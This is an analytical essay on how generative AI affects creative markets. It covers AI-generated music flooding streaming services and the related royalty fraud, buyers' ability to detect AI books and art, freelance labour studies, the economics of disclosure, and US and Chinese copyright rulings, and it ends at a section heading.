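In music, supply has run much further ahead of demand. Deezer, a French streaming service, has used software since January 2025 to detect tracks made entirely with AI. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reported nearly 90,000 such tracks a day in June, more than half of all new uploads on peak days. Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) gave the same number in October. Earlier figures from StereoNET's *AI music now accounts for half of Deezer uploads*, The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) and Music Business Worldwide's *Deezer* allow a rough estimate of how much other music was arriving.

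| Month | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | about 10% | about 90,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | about 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |

Total uploads grew by about 70% in 15 months, and almost all of the growth was AI music. Uploads of other music did not fall. Reimers and Waldfogel found a similar result for books.

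AI tracks receive only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, mostly the work of people trying to collect royalties. Across the whole catalogue, 8% of streams were fraudulent. If the 85% figure still holds, genuine plays of AI tracks make up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Fraudulent plays of AI tracks make up at most 2.6% of all streams, or about a third of all fraudulent streams, so most fraudulent streams on Deezer are of music that isn't fully AI-generated.

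An Apple executive similarly said that more than a third of the music Apple Music receives is entirely AI-generated, according to TechRadar's *‘Every label in the world is delivering AI’*. Dataconomy quotes him as putting that music's share of listening at "below 0.5% of usage".

Deezer's low figure is partly due to its policy of keeping AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. One track among hundreds was enough to count, so AI music could still be a tiny share of their listening. But the finding shows that AI music reaches many people who use services without Deezer's restrictions.

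### Who loses from real and fake streams

Streaming services usually pay musicians from a royalty pool, a fixed sum that they divide among works by each work's share of use. *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (2026) describes the two common ways to divide it. Under the pro-rata rule, an artist with 1% of all streams gets 1% of the pool. Under the user-centric rule, the service divides each subscriber's payment among the artists that subscriber played.

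Suppose a pro-rata pool holds $1 million and human musicians get 100 million streams, so each stream earns one cent. This is close to Apple Music's actual rate. Ross (2026), in *Apple Music says it demonetised two billion “fraudulent” music streams last year*, reports that the two billion demonetised streams would have earned about $17 million, or 0.85 cents each. Now suppose AI tracks also get 2 million streams, which might come from several sources.

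| Source of the AI streams | Paid per stream | Human musicians receive | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners play AI tracks in place of human ones | 1.00 cent | $980,000 | The musicians whose tracks they stopped playing |
| Listeners play AI tracks as well as human ones | 0.98 cents | $980,392 | Every musician, by 2% |
| Bots play AI tracks and nobody notices | 0.98 cents | $980,392 | Every musician, by 2% |
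| Bots play AI tracks and the service removes the streams | 1.00 cent | $1,000,000 | Nobody |

When listeners replace human music with AI tracks, the loss may fall on a small group, such as pianists who record background music for studying, while a singer whose fans stay loyal loses nothing. When listeners add AI tracks to what they already play, that singer loses 2% of their streaming income even with the same number of plays, because subscribers pay the same fee however much they listen, and that money is divided among more plays. Undetected bots reduce musicians' income by the same amount, though nobody is listening to what they play.

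Suppose, based on Deezer's figures, that AI tracks get 2% of streams and 85% of those streams are fake. If Deezer removes the fake streams, about 0.3% of the royalty pool goes to AI tracks. If it missed all the fraud across all music in its catalogue, 8% of the pool would go to fraudsters. Total fraud is therefore a bigger threat to musicians' current royalties than genuine listening to AI music, though that could change if AI music becomes more popular.

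Bots are profitable under the pro-rata rule because they can play more music than people do. Suppose a $10 subscription adds $7 to the pool and each stream pays one cent. A bot that plays three-minute songs day and night plays 14,400 in a month and earns its owner $144. Under the user-centric rule, the owner could earn back only the $7 and would need stolen accounts to make money. *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* nevertheless defends the pro-rata rule. It proves that honesty is every artist's best strategy as long as the strength of fraud technology stays below a threshold that depends on the artists' shares of genuine streams.

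AI makes this kind of fraud easier to hide. A million plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, but 100 plays each of 10,000 songs might not. At 8 cents a song, Google's Lyria 3 Pro would generate those 10,000 songs for $800, and a million streams at 0.85 cents would earn $8,500. The same paper describes the case of Michael Smith, who uploaded AI-generated songs and used thousands of bot accounts to play them before his arrest. Cheap songs make bots more useful, since a fraudster with more songs can use more bots without attracting notice.

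### Filters, deletions and fees

Deezer labels AI music and keeps it out of recommendations, and it did so for more than 42 million tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. In July, it announced that it would delete AI tracks that were used for fraud or that nobody had streamed for at least six months. It also promised to add a switch by the end of 2026 that lets listeners remove AI music from their search results.

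Filtering can hurt musicians whose work the software misjudges. Deezer says its detector misses about two in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human ones. With 90,000 AI tracks and about 95,000 others arriving each day, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and flag up to nine or ten human ones. At that rate, as many as 3,500 human tracks a year could disappear from recommendations, a small share of the total but a serious problem for the people who made them. Deezer reduces such errors by judging whole albums instead of single tracks.

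Listeners lose very little when unplayed tracks are deleted, but deletion works against the hope that cheap generation will serve tiny audiences. A birthday song that a family generated and plays once a year would be deleted under the six-month rule. The family could keep its own copy, and Deezer would no longer have to store millions of tracks that nobody wants.

Other services have stricter or looser rules. According to Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*, Bandcamp bans AI tracks and Tidal pays no royalties on them. Both policies also shut out or penalise AI musicians with real fans. Carman (2026) reports in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI* that Spotify has started asking artists to disclose their use of AI. Disclosure is cheap to run, but fraudsters have a strong incentive to lie.

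Apple has doubled its fines for streaming fraud from 5–25% to 10–50% of the royalties the fake streams would have earned, according to Music In Africa's *Apple Music flags 2 billion fraudulent streams amid AI audio surge*. Apple says fraud has fallen by 60% since the fines began four years ago. In the example of 10,000 songs, ignoring the cost of the bots, a fraudster who only forfeits the royalties when caught still makes money on average unless Apple catches more than 91% of such schemes. If Apple also charges a 50% fine, catching 60% is enough to make the fraud unprofitable on average. But this only works if Apple can collect the fine, and Music In Africa points out that fraudsters can create many AI artist profiles and abandon any that get caught.

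Limits on uploads, such as Amazon's daily limit for each author, have the same weakness. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a writer known as Coral Hart who reportedly published more than 200 romance novels in a year under 21 pen names. That is less than one book a day, and about ten a year for each name. A limit low enough to stop her would also stop some people who write quickly without AI.

A service could instead change what it pays for. Several papers discuss how to do this. One of them, *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms* (2025), describes Spotify's decision in late 2023 to charge for fraudulent streams and treat recordings of noise differently from music. Payment rules have limits, however. In the model in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026), a platform pays creators whose work passes a threshold. No choice of threshold and payment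 restores the mix of content that would exist without AI, unless the AI model reproduces that mix perfectly.

Zhang and Zhang propose taxing the volume of AI works, at a rate equal to the harm each work does by cluttering the market. A simpler version is a fee for every upload. At $1 a track, the fraudster with 10,000 songs would pay $10,000 to earn $8,500, while a band releasing a 12-song album would pay $12. Hobbyists who upload hundreds of songs would pay more than many of them could earn. The fraudster could respond by uploading 1,000 songs and having the bots play each one 1,000 times, which would still be profitable but easier to detect.

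## What buyers can tell apart and what they pay for human work

Streaming services control fees and filters. Listeners and readers could also protect human creators by paying more for human work, but they would need to know which works humans made.

### The market for lemons

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know more than buyers. His example was used cars. The owner knows whether a car is bad (a "lemon"), but the buyer doesn't, so the buyer offers what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. As they withdraw, the average car gets worse and buyers offer even less.

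Suppose readers would pay $10 for a human novel and $2 for an AI one if they could tell them apart. Human authors need $7 a copy to keep writing, while people who generate novels will accept almost any price. If a quarter of novels are AI, a reader who can't tell which is which will pay up to $8, and human authors keep writing. If half are AI, the average novel is worth only $6, so human authors stop writing and only the $2 novels remain. The switch happens when the AI share passes 37.5%, because the average value then falls below $7.

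In 2025, about 53% of new e-books on Amazon contained text detected as AI-generated, yet established authors kept writing. One reason is that readers don't choose books at random. AI books had only about 12% of the readership. At that share, the average novel people read would be worth $9.04 in this example.

Reviews and familiar names help readers avoid bad books. They help less with books that readers enjoy but wouldn't have bought if they had known how they were made. Someone who buys a bad used car finds out when it breaks down, but a reader may never learn that a model wrote a novel, so a seller who lies about it may not lose any customers.

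### When effort stops proving anything

Good sellers can try to prove they are good. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence showed that an otherwise useless effort can serve as proof if it costs good sellers less than bad ones. Suppose a tailored application letter takes $5 worth of time for a programmer who suits the job and $20 worth for one who doesn't. If the letter is worth $15 to either applicant, only the suitable programmer writes one. If software cuts those costs to $1 and $4, both write one, and the employer can't use the letters to tell them apart.

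Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where freelancers apply for one-off jobs with a price and a short letter. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. A language model scored letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they addressed the job. Letters nearly identical to another by the same freelancer got no credit for tailoring. Click records showed how long applicants spent reading the job post and writing.

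Before ChatGPT, raising a letter's score by one standard deviation improved the applicant's chances as much as cutting their asking price by $25.67, when the average was about $149. The same person wrote better-tailored letters when they spent longer on them, and people who spent longer were more likely to do the job well.

By the spring and summer of 2024, a one-standard-deviation improvement was worth only $14.85. Scores also varied more, so the value of a single point fell further, from about $9.20 to $3.30. The average score rose from 5.2 to 7.5, while average time spent fell from 1.47 minutes to 1.08. Among letters written with the site's own AI tool, higher-scoring ones had taken less time, and a good letter no longer predicted a successful job.

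The average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63 over the same period, so employers may have read each one less carefully. But *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), which also used Freelancer.com data, found a similar weakening. The correlation between how well a letter matched the job and whether the employer responded fell by 51% after the site introduced its AI tool.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which letters convey nothing, so able workers can't use them to stand out. Employers hired from the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and from the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers still came out slightly ahead, by less than 1%, because a 5% fall in wages more than made up for the less able hires.

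People read a novel for the text itself, unlike a job letter. But agents and readers have also taken polished prose as a sign that an author worked carefully on a book, and they can no longer infer that from a polished first page.

Proof of human effort could become more valuable. In experiments reported in *Labor market signals* (2026), recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on good letters written by people, though they could do so only when they knew which letters those were.

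### How well people recognise AI work

In autumn 2024, a blogger posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked readers which ones people had made. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed the answers of 11,123 people. The median score was 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The AI pictures came from people who make AI art, so they were probably harder to spot than typical low-quality AI pictures, and image models have improved since.

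Chen and colleagues also review tests of other media. In a survey of 3,002 people in three countries, most were guessing whether images, audio and text came from people or machines. In another study, readers were more likely to think a human had written a poem when it was by AI than when it was by a famous poet.

The example of the $10 and $2 novels shows how accurately human authors need readers to distinguish their work from AI's. Suppose AI writes half of all novels and readers pay according to their best guess about whether a human or AI wrote each one.

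| Guesses that are right | Price of a novel judged human | Price of a novel judged AI | Average price a human author gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $6.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| 60% | $6.80 | $5.20 | $6.16 |
| 75% | $8.00 | $4.00 | $7.00 |
| 90% | $9.20 | $2.80 | $8.56 |

Human authors need $7, so readers have to be right 75% of the time. An accuracy of 60% helps them very little.

Mistakes may also be most common with the works people like best. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to believe a human had made a picture if they had told the blogger it was their favourite. The difference was about the same for AI and human pictures. Among the people most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, and most of that 47% believed a human had made it. People may assume a human made whatever moves them, or they may enjoy a picture more because they think a human made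 it. Either way, the people most willing to buy a good AI work are likely to think it is human.

### How well software recognises it

By Deezer's own figures, its detector recognises AI music far more reliably than human listeners do.

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) cites 2023 research in which leading AI-text detectors were often right less than 80% of the time. Newer detectors seem to raise far fewer false alarms. When Reimers and Waldfogel ran Pangram's detector on Amazon e-books, it flagged almost none from before 2023, when hardly anyone could have generated a book with AI. The test doesn't show how many AI books the detector misses, especially after someone has edited them. Coral Hart, the romance writer with 21 pen names, has a proofreader look for "AI tells" in her AI-drafted books, according to The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026).

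Even rare false alarms affect many people. About 1.45 million of the e-books released in 2025 had no detected AI text. If human authors wrote all of them, a detector with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would wrongly flag about 145 books a year as AI-written, and one with a rate of one in 1,000 would wrongly flag about 1,450.

A detector's flag is also less reliable where few people use AI. Suppose a publisher receives 10,000 manuscripts, of which 50 are AI-generated. A detector that catches all 50 and wrongly flags one human manuscript in 1,000 will also flag about ten human manuscripts, so about one flag in six will be wrong.

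### The same work with a different label

Researchers test whether people value human authorship for its own sake by showing everyone the same work and changing only what they say about who made it. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), an early paper of this kind, found that disclosing AI use had no meaningful effect on how people rated short stories but lowered their ratings of emotional first-person poems.

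With more data, the same three researchers found a broader penalty. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* covers 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated creative writing lower when they believed a model had written or helped write it. The University of Michigan's Ross School of Business puts the average reduction at 6.2%.

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty for the AI label. They asked people to read one of two 200-word stories, both written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some were told that the author was human, some that it was an AI system, and some nothing about the author. Among the 254 people in the final sample, the average rating out of 7 was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. The study was too small to rule out a penalty. Its results are consistent with anything from a 0.2-point advantage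 for the AI label to a 0.6-point advantage for the human one, a range that includes a 6.2% penalty (about 0.3 points).

The label had a much larger effect on how much work people thought had gone into the story. A typical guess was 148 minutes when the story was falsely labeled as human-written and 6 minutes when it was labeled as AI-written. People who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more.

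### What people say and what they pay

In surveys, people say they strongly prefer human work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% said they would pay more for it. Béchard and Kreiman, in *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, asked 150 Americans how they would feel if they learned that AI alone had made their favourite work of art. About 62% said they would like it less, and 32% said their feelings wouldn't change.

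Experiments with real money are rarer. Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025) describes one by Abel and Johnson, in which 654 people read half of a short story labelled as written by a human or by AI. Those who saw the AI label found the story less authentic and less evocative. The researchers then asked how much of their pay for the study they would give up to read the ending. The two groups offered the same amount, although 40% of participants said they would pay less for an AI story. Abel told The Bowdoin Orient (2026) that this result surprised the researchers.

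Someone halfway through a story wants to know how it ends, whoever wrote it. The experiment did not ask people to choose between a human book and an AI one in a shop, where a small preference could decide the sale. Small differences in appeal can also lead to larger differences in attention, and in Catovic's model, with α at 0.5, a work that is 6.2% less appealing gets about 12% less attention.

The evidence suggests that people rate AI work slightly lower, but the one test with money found no premium for human work. Customers of the stock-image marketplace could filter out labelled AI pictures, and many bought them anyway. Surveys probably overstate what people would pay for human work, though they may be a better guide to what people want platforms to do.

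In November 2026, Wendel published a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries by Deezer and the polling company Ipsos. It found that 80% wanted clear labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. Among streaming users, 72% wanted to know when a service recommended a fully AI-generated track. Many people who want a label would apparently still listen, since only 41% of streaming users wanted to filter such music out and 61% would listen to it at least once out of curiosity.

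The survey also found that 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, whereas 57% of people switching to Deezer from other services had at least one such track. These were different groups, and people who switch to Deezer may not be typical. If both figures applied to the same people, at least 31% would have AI-generated music in their playlists without knowing it.

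### When creators would disclose AI use

Wu and colleagues model a platform that requires creators to label AI work but cannot catch everyone who doesn't. Suppose a work keeps a share f of its value when the audience knows that AI made it. A creator who labels the work gets f. A creator who hides it gets the full value if the platform doesn't notice. If the platform does notice, which happens with probability β, the audience also resents the concealment, so the value falls to f × k, and the creator pays a penalty p, measured here as a share of the work's full value. Labelling pays if

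f ≥ (1 − β − β × p) ÷ (1 − β × k)

The table uses the researchers' example value of 0.8 for k.

| Chance of detection | Value that must survive a label, no penalty | Value that must survive a label, 20% penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 54% |
| 75% | 63% | 25% |
| 90% | 36% | none |
| 99% | 5% | none |

Under the formula, if the audience doesn't resent concealment (k = 1) and there is no penalty, creators will disclose voluntarily only if their audience doesn't mind AI at all (f = 1).

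If a 6.2% fall in ratings meant a 6.2% fall in income, f would be about 94%, and authors should disclose AI use even when detection is poor. Yet Hart advises authors who use AI not to say so, according to *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) by Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing software. Average ratings may be a poor guide to what an author risks. Hart has received death threats, and an author whose publisher refuses AI work could lose the whole contract.

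Platforms don't always gain from requiring disclosure either. In the model, it is their best policy only when AI works are moderately good and moderately cheap to make. Once AI works are good enough, better detection reduces the platform's profit, because labels put viewers off works they would otherwise enjoy. The model also assumes that wrongly flagged human creators can appeal successfully at no cost, an assumption some writers in 2026 might dispute.

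### *Shy Girl* and later cases

Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. The publisher Hachette released it in Britain that November, where it sold 1,800 print copies, according to The Nightly's *Buzzy Horror novel Shy Girl cancelled for AI use*. An American edition was due in April 2026. Hachette asks authors to disclose whether they use AI, as countercraft notes in *What It Means that Hachette Just Canceled an AI Novel*.

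Readers had complained online for months about the prose of *Shy Girl* and suspected AI use. Hachette cancelled the American edition and discontinued the British one only after The New York Times approached it with evidence, according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026). A test by the head of Pangram suggested that AI had generated 78% of the text, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the 'uncertain new era' of AI books*. *Shy Girl* was apparently the first commercial novel that a major publisher had withdrawn over evidence of AI use.

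Ballard denied using AI. She said that a friend who edited the book had used it without her knowledge, and that she was taking legal action. If she is right, an author can sincerely promise that a book is human-made and be wrong, because someone else who worked on the text may have used AI. The publisher had the manuscript, a disclosure policy and months of public complaints, and still sold the book as an ordinary novel. Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, asked in Publishers Weekly how authors who haven't used AI will prove it.

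In November 2026, an agent withdrew Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's first novel, *Wild Horse Country*, after a British publisher's Pangram scan suggested it might be AI-generated. The deals at stake reportedly included a two-book contract in Germany, according to Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026). Mertens denies using AI and says she has 11 drafts, along with handwritten notes and research, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* (2026).

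The Canadian publisher Boréal dropped Thélyson Orélien after an outside analysis found signs of AI in the metadata of files connected with his prize-winning novel. Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026) reports that Boréal said it could not establish exactly what part AI had played and that there might never be a definite answer. The German publisher Rowohlt then cancelled its edition, citing undisclosed AI use.

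### Whether "human-made" can keep its price

If buyers pay extra for any book that claims to be human-made, people selling AI books will make the same claim, since it costs them nothing. Buyers who realise this will stop paying extra. So a "human-made" label is unlikely to raise the price of an anonymous novel or a background track for long unless someone can check the claim.

Drafts are weaker evidence of human authorship than they used to be. At the prices in the earlier novel example, a first draft and ten complete rewrites would cost about $5 with GPT-6 Luna or $400 with Claude Fable 5.2. Handwritten notes and a record of edits made over many months are harder to fake, though both can be faked. Honest authors keep drafts too, so this doesn't count against Mertens, but a publisher that accepted drafts alone as proof would soon receive fake ones.

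A claim that a person made the work is easier to believe when the buyer can watch them make it, as at a concert or a live drawing session. Authors who built a readership before 2023 can point to their earlier books, though those don't prove how they wrote the latest one. These authors also have more to lose from lying than someone who can start again under a new pen name.

Other authors could pay an independent examiner to go through their notes and interview them about the book. If that cost $500, it would add 5 cents a copy to a novel that sells 10,000 copies. For a novel that sells 57 copies, the median for a new e-book ranked 1,000th in its category and month, it would add almost $9 a copy, which is probably more than the book could sell for.

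## Prices, creators' earnings and copyright

Authors and artists who can't prove that a person made their work may have to compete with AI on price. Lower prices don't always reduce their income, because buyers may order so much more that they spend more in total, and an artist who uses AI may finish each order sooner. Copyright also affects earnings because it lets sellers charge more than it costs to make a copy.

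### How buyers respond to a lower price

Suppose buyers order 100 illustrations a month at $100 each, for a total of $10,000, and the price then halves to $50. Total spending falls to $7,500 if orders rise to 150, but grows to $15,000 if they rise to 300.

Economists call this response the price elasticity of demand, ε (epsilon). If it is the same at every price,

new spending ÷ old spending = (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − ε)

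A lower price raises total spending if the price elasticity of demand, ε, is greater than 1 and reduces it if ε is less than 1. When orders rise to 150, ε is about 0.58. When they rise to 300, it is about 1.58.

Demand for logos probably has a low elasticity, since a company needs only one, however cheap they are. Demand for portraits of people's video game characters could have a high elasticity, since many players would enjoy a portrait but have never paid for one. Subscribers to a music service pay the same fee however many songs it offers, so cheaper songs hardly change what they spend.

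### The anime model leak of 2022

On 3 October 2022, NovelAI launched an anime-style image generator for subscribers paying $10 to $25 a month. Three days later, hackers leaked the model, so anyone could download it and generate pictures for free. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) used the leak as a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange but that affects some groups and not others.

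They studied 197,068 orders placed between January 2022 and February 2023 on Mihuashi, a Chinese platform where customers commission pictures from artists. They compared "tachie", full-body drawings of anime characters, with wallpapers, which they thought the model could not make well. Their estimate of the model's effect was the change in tachie minus the change in wallpapers.

The abstract reports a 64% fall in price, a 121% rise in orders and a 56% rise in revenue, but these are changes in logarithms. The table shows them and the paper's other results as ordinary percentages.

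| Tachie orders | Average price | Number of orders | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | −47% | +235% | +76% |
| Completed orders | −39% | +223% | +97% |
| Orders for personal use | −63% | 19 times as many | 7 times as much |
| Orders for commercial use | −9% | +48% | +34% |

Taken at face value, the first row implies an elasticity of about 1.9. Most of the growth came from cheap personal orders. Commercial customers may have needed more detailed pictures than the model could produce, or worried about the model's copyright status.

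The average price could have fallen even if existing customers paid the same as before. If 100 customers were paying 1,000 yuan each and 235 new ones arrived who paid about 325 yuan each, the average price would fall by 47% and revenue would rise by 76%. The prices are also rough, because the researchers used the bottom of the range each customer offered.

A larger problem is that the study compares only two kinds of picture, so anything else that made tachie more popular than wallpapers that winter would look like an effect of AI. The paper's standard errors are practically zero because there are only two categories, not because the estimate is precise.

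After the leak, 97% of completed orders went to artists who had registered before it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing artists gained the most. But newcomers had less than five months to establish themselves, and the study doesn't show which artists used AI or how long they worked. By its estimates, artists completed 3.2 times as many orders for about twice the money, so they would have had to spend 39% less time on each order to earn as much per hour as before.

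That seems possible for simple pictures. In the later experiment with Chinese illustrators, AI saved a lot of time on passable pictures but little on the best work, so it would have helped most with the cheap personal orders that grew fastest.

### Freelance writing, translation and design

Hui, Reshef and Zhou describe their study of Upwork, a large international freelancing platform, in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*. In the six to eight months after ChatGPT's release, copyeditors, proofreaders and other freelancers who worked with text received about 2% fewer contracts a month than those in less affected jobs and earned about 5% less. Designers and other image workers had losses of the same size after DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared.

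If contracts on Upwork fell by 2% and earnings by 5%, earnings per contract fell by about 3%. On Mihuashi, the average price fell while orders rose, as happens when suppliers' costs fall and buyers respond to lower prices. When price and orders both fall, as on Upwork, it is more likely that some buyers have switched to a substitute. The leaked anime model required some technical skill, so many customers may have preferred to hire an artist who could use it, whereas anyone who could type could ask ChatGPT to correct a letter.

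Another early study found that eight months after ChatGPT appeared, clients were posting 21% fewer jobs in easily automated writing and coding, relative to manual work, according to *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026). Image generators reduced the number of image jobs by 17%. A 21% fall in posts is compatible with a 2% fall in contracts per freelancer if some freelancers leave. For example, if jobs fall from 100 to 79 and a fifth of the workers quit, those who remain have almost as much work as before. But in writing and translation, demand fell faster than the number of freelancers, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), so competition for the remaining work increased.

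The evidence on images is less consistent. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) describes an early Upwork study that found that jobs fell in text and coding but not in image work.

In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 Upwork workers until March 2026. They scored each type of job by the share of its tasks that workers could do at least twice as fast with a language model, without loss of quality. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the number of contracts in the most exposed jobs, such as translation, fell by 7.0% relative to jobs with no exposure. The gap widened to 9.6% over the last four quarters of the study.

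Siddiq and Zhang also used workers' profiles to predict how many contracts each would get, and measured how much each part of the profile contributed to the prediction. In the most exposed jobs, the combined contribution of workers' self-descriptions, qualifications and reputations fell by about 7.8%, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. The fall is partly arithmetic, because the contributions have to shrink when total demand shrinks, so the rise for price is more informative, though small. Clients also shifted towards cheaper workers, and highly qualified workers lost some of their advantage. They call this commoditisation, meaning that clients increasingly treat workers as interchangeable.

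This is evidence against the argument that cheap drafts make skilled people more valuable. Hui and colleagues likewise found that the most successful freelancers lost the most contracts and earnings. But both studies cover short jobs, where clients often want only a competent text. An experienced editor may earn less from correcting letters but be worth more to a publisher with a thousand manuscripts.

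Siddiq and Zhang's results are of little use for judging AI's effect on illustrators, photographers or musicians, because the study's scores measure exposure to language models. Photography therefore scores only 0.02 out of 1, and audio and music production counts as unexposed. If people in those fields have lost work to image and music generators, the comparison would understate AI's overall effect. The study also leaves out workers who closed their accounts before March 2026, who may have lost the most.

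Raw counts of Upwork projects from 2025 show much larger falls. Writing projects fell by 32% in a year, according to Mediabistro's *Go Freelance*, which cites an analysis of 2.2 million projects. Translation projects fell by 20% and IT and networking projects by 27%, according to The Financial Express' *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs*. Eleven of the twelve main categories shrank. These figures have no comparison group, so they also reflect anything besides AI that reduced hiring on Upwork that year. Beginners may have suffered most, since entry-level projects fell from 15% of the total to less than 9%.

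Some freelancers have gained. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites a study in which demand rose for skilled workers in jobs that complement AI, such as machine learning programming, but fell for novices in the same jobs. Upwork (2026) reports that freelancers who do AI-related work on its platform earn 34% more per hour, a message that benefits the company. These freelancers may already have had better-paid skills, so the difference doesn't show that a typical illustrator could earn 34% more by learning to use AI.

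### Pay across the arts

Freelance platforms cover only part of the creative workforce. In *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, Makridis (2025) used official US earnings and employment data from 2017 to 2024 to compare artistic occupations that language models could affect more with those they could affect less. He found little sign of a fall in earnings through 2023, and some estimates were slightly positive. Employment in the more exposed occupations grew more slowly in 2023 by some measures but not by others.

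These results are compatible with the Upwork studies. A theatre or design studio may keep its staff on the same salaries for years, while a client who needs a product description can stop hiring freelancers immediately. Makridis's main results also cover only about a year after ChatGPT's release, when image, music and video generators were much weaker than they are now. They rule out a sudden collapse in pay but not a gradual decline since 2023.

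Evidence on stock photographers and musicians mostly concerns sales and listening. Sales of non-AI pictures fell by 32% on the stock-image marketplace. The price per picture there is fixed, so sellers' income from these pictures probably fell too. Genuine listening to AI tracks on Deezer is still too rare to have taken much from human musicians.

### Who gains when production gets cheaper

The $100 illustration shows how the savings might be shared. Suppose each illustration used to take the artist two hours and now takes one, and competition has halved the price. The platform takes 5%, as Mihuashi does, and generating ten drafts costs 50 cents, as in the earlier example.

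| Per month | Before | 150 orders at $50 | 300 orders at $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $10,000 | $7,500 | $15,000 |
| Platform's commission | $500 | $375 | $750 |
| Model provider's revenue | $0 | $75 | $150 |
| Artists' income | $9,500 | $7,050 | $14,100 |
| Artists' hours | 200 | 150 | 300 |
| Artists' income per hour | $47.50 | $47.00 | $47.00 |
| Gain to buyers | | $6,250 | $10,000 |

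The last row assumes that new buyers pay an average of $25 less than the most they would have paid. Buyers gain the most in both cases. Artists earn almost the same per hour as before, but the amount of work changes. With 150 orders, they lose a quarter of their paid hours.

An artist who adopts AI before competitors do can earn much more. As long as the price stays at $100, an artist who finishes a picture in an hour earns $94.50 an hour. That advantage disappears when other artists work as fast and undercut one another.

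The platform earns a commission on total spending, so it loses income when a client uses a model instead of hiring a freelancer. Model providers earn very little from each picture, and competition from free models limits what they can charge. NovelAI earned nothing from the pictures people made with its leaked model, however much they paid for them.

The owner of a famous character is in a stronger position, because a drawing and the right to use the character are complements. Suppose a company would pay up to $120 for a poster of the character. If an artist charges $100 to draw it, the owner can charge at most $20 for a licence, but if the picture costs $24, the owner can charge up to $96. If nobody owned the character, competition would bring the price of the poster down to about $24, and the company would keep the difference.

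A writer's name can work the same way if readers want that writer's next book. A good Upwork rating is different because clients mainly use it to tell whether the work will be competent. The rating loses value if clients can also count on a model for competent work.

### Copyright in works made with AI

In the United States, copyright does not protect a work that AI made alone. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court ruled in March 2025 that copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026. The courts did not decide how much a person using AI as a tool must contribute for the work to be protected.

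The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone do not give people enough control over the result to make them its authors, at least with the systems then available. A person can still own the copyright in text or drawings they supply, in their edits, and in a creative arrangement of AI-generated parts. Trying a prompt many times and keeping the best picture, which the Office compared to rolling dice again, does not make someone the picture's author.

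Human direction of AI-generated work may be valuable to a client without giving the client a copyright. If an art director picks the best of a hundred AI-generated drafts, a rival company could legally copy the picture. Copyright may protect an illustrator's changes, however, such as half an hour spent repainting the face and hands.

Chinese courts have been more willing to protect AI-generated images. In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a man owned the copyright in a picture of a young woman that he had made with Stable Diffusion. The court treated his choice of prompts and settings as a creative contribution and ordered a blogger who had used the picture to pay him 500 yuan. Users still have to show what they contributed. Another Chinese court later refused to protect AI pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs because the person who generated them could not show this.

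The American rule matters most for the few AI works that sell well. The best-selling novel with substantial AI text in the earlier study of Amazon sales brought in $643,000 in a year. If a model had written all of it, a rival could legally sell the same text for a few cents a copy. But copying any passages a person wrote would be illegal, and an outsider can rarely tell which those are. The rule gives human authors a small advantage, but it doesn't stop anyone from generating new books that compete with theirs.

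### Market dilution as an argument against fair use

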